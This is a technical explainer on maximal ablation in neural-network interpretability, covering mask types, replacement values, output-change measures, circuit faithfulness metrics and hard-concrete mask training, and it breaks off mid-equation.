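# Ablating neural network components while preserving the output: how masks are made and what maximal ablation shows

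## What are ablation, masks and maximal ablation?

Ablating part of a neural network means switching that part off, or replacing its value with an uninformative one, and checking how the output changes. A mask holds one number for each part, where 1 leaves the part alone, 0 switches it off, and anything between weakens it. Maximal ablation is the search for the mask that switches off as many parts as possible while the output stays the same, either on a single input or over a whole task. If a network with millions of parts still gives its answer with only a few dozen running, those few dozen seem like a good place to start explaining the answer, but it is not obvious that they are.

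The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this research is needed because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Nobody wrote the algorithm that the finished network runs, so researchers have to study the network's parts to find it.

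### The parts of a language model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design used in current language models. A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer with four layers and about 67 million parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They then split it into parts.

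Most parameters are weights. A weight is one entry in a matrix, and it sets how strongly one number coming into the matrix affects one number going out. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and outputs a single number, its activation. Each layer of the model has 3,072 neurons in a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position in the text separately.

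Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the text. The model has six heads per layer.

Heads and MLP blocks pass information to each other through the residual stream, which in this model is a list of 768 numbers at each position. The stream starts as a numerical encoding of the token, and every head and MLP block adds its output to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory and points out that researchers can look at one head's contribution separately because each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it. This also makes ablation convenient, because switching off a head means dropping one term from a sum.

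A final matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (50,277 here). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the model's output distribution, which is usually what has to stay the same when parts of the model are removed.

### What a mask can cover

A component is any part of a network that a mask can cover: a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a connection between two parts, or a learned piece of a weight matrix. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) use the term for anything from a single neuron to an entire transformer layer. A mask's kept set is the set of components it leaves in place. How the mask's number is used in the calculation depends on the kind of component. The table gives the three common cases with zero as the replacement, though an average or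 a value from another input can be used instead.

| The mask sits on | What changes | What m = 0 removes |
|---|---|---|
| a unit, such as a neuron or head | its output h becomes m × h | the unit and everything it passes on |
| a weight | the weight w becomes m × w | one entry of one matrix |
| a connection from component j to component i | i receives m × (output of j) | j's effect on i, and nothing else |

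These differ a lot in granularity. Each neuron in the model above has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, and setting the neuron's mask to zero removes all 1,536 at once. Removing a neuron by masking individual weights is hard. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a neuron stays active until the mask has removed every one of its incoming weights, so a mask can delete most of the weights in a network and leave nearly all the neurons active.

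Cutting a connection between two components removes one input from the later component, but both still run, and every other component still receives the earlier one's output. A mask on whole heads can't cut a single connection. As Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, such a mask either keeps a head with all its connections or drops it entirely, and their own method therefore masks weights and connections together. The number of connections to mask grows with the square of the number of components. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million connections in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, even though they divide the model no more finely than heads and MLP blocks.

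These units may not match the way the network divides up its work. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore learn the units first, by writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. A rank-one matrix is the outer product of two vectors, so each entry is a number from the first vector times a number from the second. The mask multiplies each subcomponent before they are summed. A single subcomponent can spread across several attention heads. They split their model's 24 matrices, not counting those that encode and decode tokens, into 38,912 subcomponents.

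### Removing one part, or all the others

"Ablation" refers to two different experiments. In one, a researcher ablates a single component and leaves the rest of the network intact. If a behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it. In the other, the researcher ablates everything except a chosen set of components. If the behaviour survives, that set is sufficient for it.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two imaginary circuits to show the difference between necessary and sufficient components. Suppose a component C responds only when both A and B are active. Removing either A or B silences C, so both are necessary, but A alone is not sufficient. Now suppose that C responds when either A or B is active. Either one is then sufficient, but removing just one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests components one at a time will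 conclude that neither matters. Real transformers contain arrangements of the second kind, in which some heads do little until another head is removed and then perform part of its function.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, ran both experiments on a real six-layer model of protein sequences. Proteins usually begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model predicts methionine when the first position is hidden. Zeroing one head in the last layer, at the hidden position only, broke that prediction in about 65% of sequences, while zeroing any other head in that layer hardly mattered. But when that head was the only one left in place, the model predicted methionine just 5% of the time. With only a certain first-layer head in place, it predicted methionine 50% of the time, and with both heads, 100%. The last-layer head depends on something that the first-layer head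 supplies.

Whether a kept set is sufficient also depends on what else the experimenter leaves running. When Jedryszek and Crook zeroed components at every position instead of only at the hidden one, the most common minimal set changed and included the MLP blocks of layers 1, 2 and 4 along with the attention of layer 6.

A circuit is a kept set, with its connections, that researchers propose as the part of the network that performs some behaviour. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, note that the word also has looser uses. A good case for a circuit includes both experiments. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, isolated small circuits for simple Python-coding tasks. Performance held up when they ablated everything else, and fell severely when they ablated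 only the circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a sufficient set "the" mechanism when other pathways might work equally well.

### Stating the problem exactly

Maximal ablation is the sufficiency experiment with as many components ablated as possible while preserving the output. Defining it exactly requires a measure of how much the mask keeps and a measure of how much the output changes.

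The first is L0, the number of components that the mask does not fully ablate, which is the number of nonzero entries in m. The mask (1, 0.5, 0, 0) has an L0 of 2 because a half-ablated component still counts in full. In the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, L0 averages 205 per position in the text, out of roughly 10,000 subcomponents that the model ever uses, though keeping only those 205 reduces accuracy somewhat.

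The second is usually the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an original distribution p and an ablated one q, it is

D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Take a model with two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The original network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablated network gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which comes to 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23. Had the ablated network given 0.5 and 0.5, the figure would be 0.37; had it swapped the two answers, 1.76. Identical distributions give exactly zero. The order matters, since exchanging p and q in the first example gives 0.31 instead of 0.23. And an improvement counts as a change: if "yes" is correct and the ablated network raises it to 0.97, the divergence is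 still about 0.05.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, apply the measure to single weights, the smallest components of a model. They set one weight to zero, run the original and altered models on the same text, and compute the divergence between their predictions at every position. The weight matters most at the positions where the divergence is largest.

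Now write f(x) for the network's output on input x, and f(x; m) for its output with the mask m in place. Maximal ablation is the problem

minimise L0(m) subject to D(f(x), f(x; m)) ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest change that the researcher will tolerate. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, set up nearly this problem for masks over input tokens and internal states, and required the limit to hold for every input in the dataset. They let the mask vary from input to input. For a circuit that serves a whole task, one mask has to do for all the inputs, and Haider and colleagues accordingly ask for the smallest subnetwork whose loss (its error score on the task) exceeds the full network's by no more than ε. Bhaskar and colleagues turn the problem round: they fix how much the mask must remove and look for the smallest divergence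 at that size.

Solving any of these directly is hopeless for a real network. With n components there are 2ⁿ ways to switch each one on or off, and L0 moves in whole steps, so it offers no slope for an optimiser to follow. In practice researchers let the entries of m take any value from 0 to 1 and minimise a single penalised sum:

D(f(x), f(x; m)) + λ Σ mᵢ.

The number λ sets how much the divergence may rise when a component is removed. At λ = 0.01, a component is removed if doing so raises the divergence by less than 0.01, and otherwise it stays. The sum of the mask equals L0 when every entry is 0 or 1, and is lower than L0 when some entries are partial. For example, the mask (1, 0.5, 0, 0) has a sum of 1.5 and an L0 of 2.

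Engineers have long used similar mathematics to prune networks so that they run faster or fit on smaller machines. Maximal ablation instead aims to explain the original network. A pruned network that does the same task by a different method can still be useful to an engineer, but it would be wrong as an explanation of the original.

### A network of four units

A network small enough to solve by hand shows what the search returns. It has four units, and on some input they contribute 3, 2, −2 and 0 to an output that is simply their sum, 3. With a mask in place, the output is

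3m₁ + 2m₂ − 2m₃ + 0m₄.

Real language models have a rough counterpart to this. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) write a model's logits as a sum of contributions from its heads and MLP blocks. They caution that this sum captures only direct contributions, since a component also changes the input to later components. The four units have no such indirect effects.

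If each unit is either on or off, there are sixteen possible masks. With unit 1 off, the output can only be −2, 0 or 2, so unit 1 has to stay. With unit 1 on, the output is 3 only if units 2 and 3 are both on or both off. Unit 4 makes no difference either way. That leaves four kept sets that give exactly 3:

- units 1, 2, 3 and 4 (L0 of 4)
- units 1, 2 and 3 (L0 of 3)
- units 1 and 4 (L0 of 2)
- unit 1 alone (L0 of 1)

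The smallest set contains only the first unit, and it solves the maximal-ablation problem with ε = 0. Units 2 and 3 are ablated because they cancel each other, so the result doesn't show whether the network used them.

The penalised form gives the same answer as long as λ, the penalty for each unit kept, isn't too large. Since the output is a single number, D can be its difference from 3. The total to minimise is then λ if we keep only unit 1, 4λ if we keep all four units, and 3 if we keep none, because the whole output is lost. Keeping only unit 1 gives the lowest total for any λ between 0 and 3. Above 3, the empty mask gives the lowest total, and the output falls to zero.

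## What replaces an ablated component, and when does the output count as unchanged?

In the four-unit network, ablating a unit removed a term from a sum, and the output was a single number, so any change was easy to see. In a language model, the layers after an ablated component still receive some value in its place, and they process a 0 like any other number. The output is 50,277 probabilities, which can stay the same in one respect and change in another. So a researcher has to choose a replacement value and a test for the output, and the same kept set can score very well or very badly depending on those choices.

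Write h(x) for a component's activation on input x, and r for the replacement value. With a mask entry of m, later components receive

m h(x) + (1 − m) r.

### Zero, mean, resample and counterfactual replacement

Many of the experiments below use a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt is something like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave the ball to", and the right continuation is "Anna". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, can do this.

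Zero ablation sets r = 0. It tests whether the network can produce a behaviour with nothing from the component. But 0 may be a very unusual value for that component. If a neuron's activation is always between 8 and 10, later layers have adapted to getting about 9, and a 0 can disrupt them even if the neuron's small variations never mattered. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation in its main experiments but acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation. Li and Janson discuss an exception, which is dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so trains later layers to treat 0 as the absence of a signal. Dropout also encourages the network to spread the same work over many components, which makes it harder to explain.

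Mean ablation sets r = E[h(X′)], the component's average activation over a dataset of inputs X′. This keeps whatever is constant across the dataset and removes whatever varies, so it tests whether the output depends on how the component's activation on this input differs from the average. What it keeps depends heavily on the dataset. An average over IOI prompts still carries the signal that a name should come next, because that is true of every IOI prompt, while an average over general web text mostly loses it. The average can also be a value the component never takes, such as 5 for a neuron that outputs 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half.

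Peak ablation is meant to address that last problem. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) sorted each neuron's activations into narrow bins and used the value of the fullest bin as the replacement. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with peak values, 50% with means and 48% with zeros. In an image model, the three methods gave indistinguishable results.

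Resample ablation sets r = h(X′) for one other input X′, drawn at random. This gives the component a value that it actually takes on some input, but the value carries information about the wrong input and may contradict everything else in the network. Resample ablation can also give quite different results from mean ablation. Suppose a later neuron fires only when it receives more than 7 from the neuron that outputs 0 or 10. It never fires with the mean of 5, but it fires half the time with resampled values.

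Counterfactual replacement sets r = h(π(x)), where π(x) is x altered only in the respect that matters for the task. For the prompt above, it could be "When Ruth and Peter went to the park, Simon gave the ball to". The length and grammar are the same and only the names differ, so the experiment tests whether the component carries information about the names. (Many papers call this resampling too, or activation patching.) Counterfactual replacement is the most precise of the four methods, but someone has to design the altered prompts for every task, and for some behaviours there may be no good ones. Li and Janson add that h(π(x)) still depends on x, so the ablated component may still pass on useful information. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried several ways of altering the inputs to a protein model that detects repeated sequences, and found that the choice changed the size of the circuit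 more than the underlying mechanism.

All of these can put a network into states that it never reaches in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this to be common across a wide range of interventions. Li and Janson think it is close to unavoidable, because one can usually work out a neuron's activation from the others in its layer, and changing it alone creates a combination that never occurs naturally. An unnatural state may be harmless if what is unnatural about it doesn't affect later layers.

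Telling the harmless cases from the bad ones is difficult. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every ordinary prompt in their test set, but an intervention could produce the expected answer by activating them. On a pronoun task, these interventions tended to leave the activation closer to natural ones than usual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units being active outside their normal range. That is reassuring, but this check is unreliable for pathways in which each unit looks normal and only the combination is odd.

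### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson base their own proposal on how well the model could have done without the component. They argue that replacing a component does damage by deleting information, for example when a head no longer passes on the name "Anna", and that it can also do damage by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. If the head instead passes on "Ruth" from another prompt, the model may treat the input as a different one, or the head's output may conflict with that of other heads so badly that later activations stop making sense. Only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance.

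Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant a* that does the least damage on average:

a* = argminₐ E[D(f(X), f(X; h = a))].

Here f(X; h = a) is the model's output when the component has the value a on every input. There is no formula for a*, so it is initialized at the mean and improved by gradient descent.

A zero, a mean and a randomly resampled value are all independent of the current input, so each deletes all the information the component carried about that input. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. The least damaging replacement therefore gives the best estimate of the damage from deletion alone. A random replacement can't do less expected damage than the best constant, a*, because its expected damage is an average over constants, and an average is never lower than the minimum.

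They tested this on IOI by ablating the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time. The middle column compares the damage from optimal ablation with that from each other method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the counterfactual ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Replacement | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
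|---|---|---|
| zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| mean of counterfactuals | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

If the argument is right, spoofing accounts for nearly 90% of the damage from zero ablation for the median component. Optimal ablation also agrees best with counterfactual replacement, which is encouraging because optimal ablation doesn't require anyone to design altered prompts.

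The gaps between replacement methods remain when most of the network is ablated at once. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with their own method, uniform gradient sampling. With 1,000 connections kept, the divergence under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual replacement, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. They also compared circuits with an IOI circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence 29% lower than the handmade one. Under the other replacements, smaller circuits had divergences 84–85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because the handmade circuit came from careful study and probably contains the important parts. That's plausible, but the handmade circuit could also be missing parts that a well-chosen constant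 makes up for.

A constant can carry a good deal of information about the task, even though it carries none about the current input. Li and Janson fit it on IOI prompts, so it may well push the model toward outputting a name. A kept set that passes under optimal ablation is therefore sufficient together with constants tuned to the task, and may not be sufficient without them.

### How much circuit scores depend on the method

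Circuit researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how well the kept components reproduce the full model's behaviour. By 2024, researchers had published a small number of circuits with good faithfulness scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested three of these circuits after changing details of the tests.

They list six details that vary between experiments:

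- how finely the researcher divides the model
- whether the ablation applies to components, to connections or to whole paths from input to output
- the replacement value
- whether it applies at every token position or only at some
- whether the experiment spoils a normal run or repairs a run on an altered prompt
- whether it changes the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

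The best-known case is the IOI circuit, which researchers found by hand. They replaced the heads outside the circuit with means, at particular token positions, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference (the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one). But they had described the circuit as a set of connections. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit produced a larger logit difference than the full model. Resampling gave lower scores than means, and so did ablating at every position. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

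The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit recovers 100%. But if we first compute a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that computing percentages first gave substantially higher scores.

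Keeping extra connections can raise a circuit's score. Some tests keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one of them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the effect of this practice on circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text. It raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected.

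The second circuit that Miller and colleagues examined completes the documentation of Python functions in a small attention-only model. The circuit performed much better when they replaced its ablated connections with mean values than with resampled ones.

The third circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. Its score is how often the correct sport has the highest logit among football, baseball and basketball. The score dropped to 0% when activations outside the circuit were resampled instead of replaced with their means. This is worse than chance, the roughly 33% that the model gets when all of it is mean-ablated, because the resampled activations come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so push the output towards a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues also note that the original researchers only wanted to find where the recall happens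 and hadn't claimed to have the full circuit.

They conclude that the prompts and the replacement together define the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to stay in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be removed. Both circuits are correct because each ablation method defines a different task. Similarly, zero ablation suits someone who wants an IOI circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name, and mean ablation suits someone who takes that prediction for granted.

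A reader replied online that the difficulty mostly goes away if you state your question clearly enough, because the question then determines which ablation to use. For instance, you'd use zeros to learn how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. The authors agreed that this was what they had been trying to say. It's good advice, but a clear question can still allow more than one ablation. "Which parts tell the two names apart?" is fairly clear, yet you could answer it with either mean or counterfactual replacement.

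More recent comparisons suggest that large effects persist when the replacement values change, but that the rankings and sizes of effects often don't. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made the model return to ordinary addition on 100% of the test problems, whether the replacement values were zeros, means, or chosen separately for each problem.

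Rankings of components are more sensitive to the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, on IOI. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the backups with a score of 0.60 under zero ablation and 0.75 under mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which measures a head's effect when others are also ablated, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four replacements tested. So some of the sensitivity seems to come from ablating heads one at a time.

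*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared circuit sizes in an image classifier and a version with 90% of its weights pruned. With mean ablation, the pruned model's circuits were larger by 1.46 percentage points of all nodes (the maskable activations). With replacement activations from images of another class, the difference was 0.18 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so a researcher who used only mean ablation would have overestimated pruning's effect on circuit size.

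Zero ablation can also make a poor circuit look good. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) ablated attention heads in Llama models and found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. For several languages, a comparison set of heads outperformed the proposed circuit when all other heads were zeroed, yet removing the comparison set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, or that several sets of heads could perform the task.

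Gao and colleagues tested their small circuits for Python tasks by replacing each ablated component with its mean value. They found a stricter test, which draws replacements from the full range of training text, much harder to satisfy, but they argue that using means doesn't lose too much by comparison.

### Weight masks and partial ablation

A mask on weights needs no replacement activation. At m = 0, the weight's term drops out of the next neuron's sum, and the neuron computes its activation for each input from the remaining terms. The result is an ordinary network with some weights set to zero. Masks on subcomponents don't need a replacement activation either.

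This doesn't solve the problem of strange states. Suppose a weight is 2 and the activation coming into it averages 5. Removing the weight lowers the next neuron's total by 10 on average, just as zero-ablating that connection would. To keep the average total unchanged, one would have to add 10 back as a constant. Li and Janson mention a pruning method that does something close to this. It multiplies a block's output by γ and adds a trained constant β, so only β remains when γ reaches 0.

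Suppose a partially ablated component has an activation of 6 and a replacement value of 2, and a later neuron fires only if it receives more than 3. At m = 0.3, the neuron receives 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 and still fires. At m = 0.25, it receives exactly 3 and doesn't fire. Partial ablation can therefore show how far a component can be weakened before something downstream stops working.

A mask entry of 0.3 keeps all of the component's information, so it doesn't show that 30% of the information is enough. If the activation had been 8 instead of 6, the later neuron would have received 3.8 instead of 3.2, so the difference between the two inputs is still there at 0.3 times its original size. Later layers may be able to enlarge it again, for example through normalisation. Only m = 0 removes the information, which is a good reason for L0 to count a partly ablated component in full.

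### Four tests of an unchanged output

Researchers commonly compare the full output distribution, the top answer, a logit difference, or the score on the correct answer. These measures can disagree completely. Suppose the full model, given the prompt about Anna and Tom, divides its probability among "Anna", "Tom" and "the", and three kept sets give the outputs below. The logit difference between two tokens is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so for the full model it is ln(0.50/0.10) = 1.61. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of "Anna", so lower is better.

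| | "Anna" | "Tom" | "the" | Top answer | Logit difference | KL divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Anna | 1.61 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Kept set A | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | the | 1.61 | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Kept set B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Anna | 2.89 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Kept set C | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.46 | the | 1.48 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Set A preserves the logit difference exactly, but its top answer is "the". Set B has the correct top answer and the best loss, but its distribution is the furthest from the original. Set C barely changes the distribution, but it fails the top-answer test because the full model's top answers were nearly tied.

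Set B's logit difference is 180% of the original. Real circuits can overshoot by much more. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in a small Pythia model with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 would match the full model. Scores like this usually come from a formula that takes the fully ablated network as its zero point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes it as

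faithfulness = (circuit − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated),

where each term is an average score on the task. The zero point depends on the replacement value. If the full model is always right, then a circuit with 60% accuracy has a faithfulness of 0.6 when the fully ablated network scores 0%, and 0.4 when it scores 33%, as in the two versions of the sports test.

A narrower test lets the search remove more of the network. The logit difference between two names doesn't include the logit for "the", so a circuit for it can leave out the components that make the model predict a name instead of another word. Zhang's image classifier suggests how large this effect might be. Circuits for different classes shared a core of 11.9% of the nodes when they were trained to choose among all 1,000 classes, and 2.66% when each only had to decide whether an image belonged to one class. This comparison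 is rough because the two sets of circuits also differed in other ways.

Agreement on the top answer can also be high by luck. If a model says "alligator" for 5% of images, then a circuit that never says "alligator" agrees with it 95% of the time. Zhang therefore uses Cohen's κ, which is

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the useless alligator circuit, chance agreement is also 95%, so κ is 0. When Zhang matched circuits on plain agreement, those of one heavily pruned model seemed to need 14.2% of the nodes, compared with 15.9% when matched on κ.

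### The model's own answers or the correct ones

A search can compare the masked network's outputs with the full model's outputs or with the correct labels. If the model is always right, the choice makes little difference to the top answer. When the model makes a mistake, the two targets conflict, and a search that uses labels will reward a set of kept components for correcting the mistake.

Li and Janson give the example of a model that computes a nearly perfect prediction and then adds some noise, which changes individual predictions but doesn't make them better or worse on average. A kept set without the noise matches the model's performance on the labels but not its individual predictions. They also prefer to compare with the model's own outputs because each example is then more informative. A text contains only one actual next word at each position, whereas the model gives a probability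 for every word in its vocabulary.

Zhang found that the danger of training masks on labels goes beyond correcting the classifier's mistakes, because the masks can also make it follow a rule that it doesn't normally use. In one experiment, Zhang trained masks to make the classifier give the answer for one class when it saw images of an unrelated class, such as "alligator" for pizzas. Masks that kept 19.0% of the nodes, with all weights unchanged, did this with 92.9% accuracy on images that they hadn't been trained on. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, so that there was no rule to find, accuracy was 52.5%, close to chance. It seems that a large network contains enough material to build consistent rules that it never uses, and that a search based only on labels can't distinguish these from the rules it does use.

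Something similar happened with circuits trained on ordinary labels. In a model that had lost 90% of its weights, these circuits separated their classes from the rest with 90.4% accuracy, while the model reached only 82.6%. Zhang therefore trained the main study's circuits to match the model's own decisions, which does not reward a mask for being right where the model is wrong.

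## How is a mask of zeros and ones trained by gradient descent?

Most mask searches use gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. For each adjustable number, gradient descent calculates how a small change would affect the total to be minimised, a rate of change called the gradient. It then moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the total. In a mask search, the network's weights usually stay fixed and only the mask changes.

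A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient. Suppose each component has a trainable score θ, and its mask is 1 if θ is above zero and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0.4, a small change in θ leaves the mask at 1, so the output and the number of kept components stay the same, and the gradient is zero. The same is true at every score except θ = 0, where the mask jumps and the gradient is undefined, so gradient descent would never move the scores.

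If the mask can take values between 0 and 1, it has a gradient, and the search can also remove components whose effects cancel, which testing components one at a time can't do. In the earlier four-unit network, the output is 3m₁ + 2m₂ − 2m₃ + 0m₄. Switching off unit 2 alone changes the output from 3 to 1, and switching off unit 3 alone changes it to 5, so a one-at-a-time search keeps both. Gradient descent can lower m₂ and m₃ together and leave the output at 3.

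But Li and Janson point out that mask values adjusted directly can get stuck between 0 and 1, and that a component with a mask value of 0.3 still passes on all its information. The methods below either add noise to the masks during training or force them to be exactly 0 or 1.

### Hard concrete masks

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, introduced a noisy mask that several circuit searches have since adopted. They wanted smaller and faster networks, so they trained the weights together with the masks. They made each mask random and trained its probability of being nonzero. The expected number of kept components is then a sum of probabilities, which changes smoothly.

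A plain coin flip for each mask would give a smooth count, but the output would still depend on the flip, which has no gradient. One workaround, called REINFORCE, is to try many random masks and favour those that did well, but its gradient estimates are very noisy. Louizos and colleagues instead drew each mask from a distribution they called "hard concrete", which often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1 and can also give any value in between.

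Each component has one trainable number, log α, and a higher value makes the component more likely to stay. Each training step draws a mask as follows:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + log α) / β). The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the result: t = s(ζ − γ) + γ.
4. Clamp it: m = min(1, max(0, t)).

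Louizos and colleagues used β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, so the third step stretches the range from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1). Without the stretch, the mask would never be exactly 0, because a sigmoid never reaches 0. At log α = 0, a draw of u = 0.5 gives s = 0.5 and a mask of 0.5. A draw of 0.3 gives s = 0.22 and a mask of 0.16. A draw of 0.1 gives s = 0.036, which stretches to −0.057, so the clamp sets the mask to 0.

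The constant β is called the temperature. Lowering it pushes s towards 0 or 1, and at β = 0 the mask becomes a coin flip again and loses its gradient. When β is above 0, all the randomness comes from u and the mask is an ordinary function of u and log α, so the gradient can pass from the output back through the mask to log α.

The probability that a mask is nonzero has an exact formula. The mask is above 0 when t is above 0, which means that s is above −γ/(ζ − γ), or 1/12 with these constants. Undoing the sigmoid turns this into a condition on the noise:

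ln u − ln(1 − u) > β ln(−γ/ζ) − log α.

The left side follows the logistic distribution, which exceeds any number c with probability sigmoid(−c). Therefore

P(m ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − β ln(−γ/ζ)).

Here β ln(−γ/ζ) is (2/3) ln(1/11), or about −1.60, so the probability is sigmoid(log α + 1.60). That gives 0.83 at log α = 0 and 0.20 at log α = −3. The same reasoning gives the probability of a mask of exactly 1:

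| log α | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% |

Training minimises the divergence D, computed with the sampled masks, plus λ times the sum of these probabilities. The second term can be computed without sampling. To mask a whole neuron, one draws a single mask and applies it to all the neuron's weights.

A clamped mask passes no gradient from the output, so only unclamped draws provide a output gradient that can restore a useful component the search has nearly removed. These make up 19% of draws at log α = −3 and about 1% at −6.

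Values of log α aren't comparable across papers. Bhaskar and colleagues, who put hard concrete masks on connections, multiply the noise by 2/3 instead of dividing it by 2/3, and they leave log α unscaled. As a result, at log α = 0 their masks are nonzero about 97% of the time instead of 83%.

Hard concrete masks have a mixed record as a way of compressing networks. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran thousands of experiments on a translation model and an image classifier. They found that this method and another complex one performed inconsistently at that scale, and that simply removing the smallest weights did as well or better. This matters less for interpretability, because a circuit search has to find the components a particular task needs, and the smallest weights are the same whatever the task. But it's a good reason not to assume that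 a trained mask is close to the best one.

### Gumbel-sigmoid masks and straight-through gradients

Yu and colleagues describe a similar mask, the Gumbel-sigmoid. It has a trainable number l and a temperature τ, and it uses two uniform draws:

s = sigmoid((l − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂)) / τ).

The noise has the same logistic distribution as ln u − ln(1 − u), so s is the hard concrete variable before the stretch and the clamp, with l in place of log α and τ in place of β.

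This s never reaches 0 or 1, so Yu and colleagues round it to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The rounded mask is 1 with probability sigmoid(l), whatever the temperature. Rounding has no gradient, however, so they use a trick called the straight-through estimator. The network runs with the rounded mask, and the gradient calculation then proceeds as though the rounding had never happened. They write the mask as

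m = [1(s > 0.5) − s] + s,

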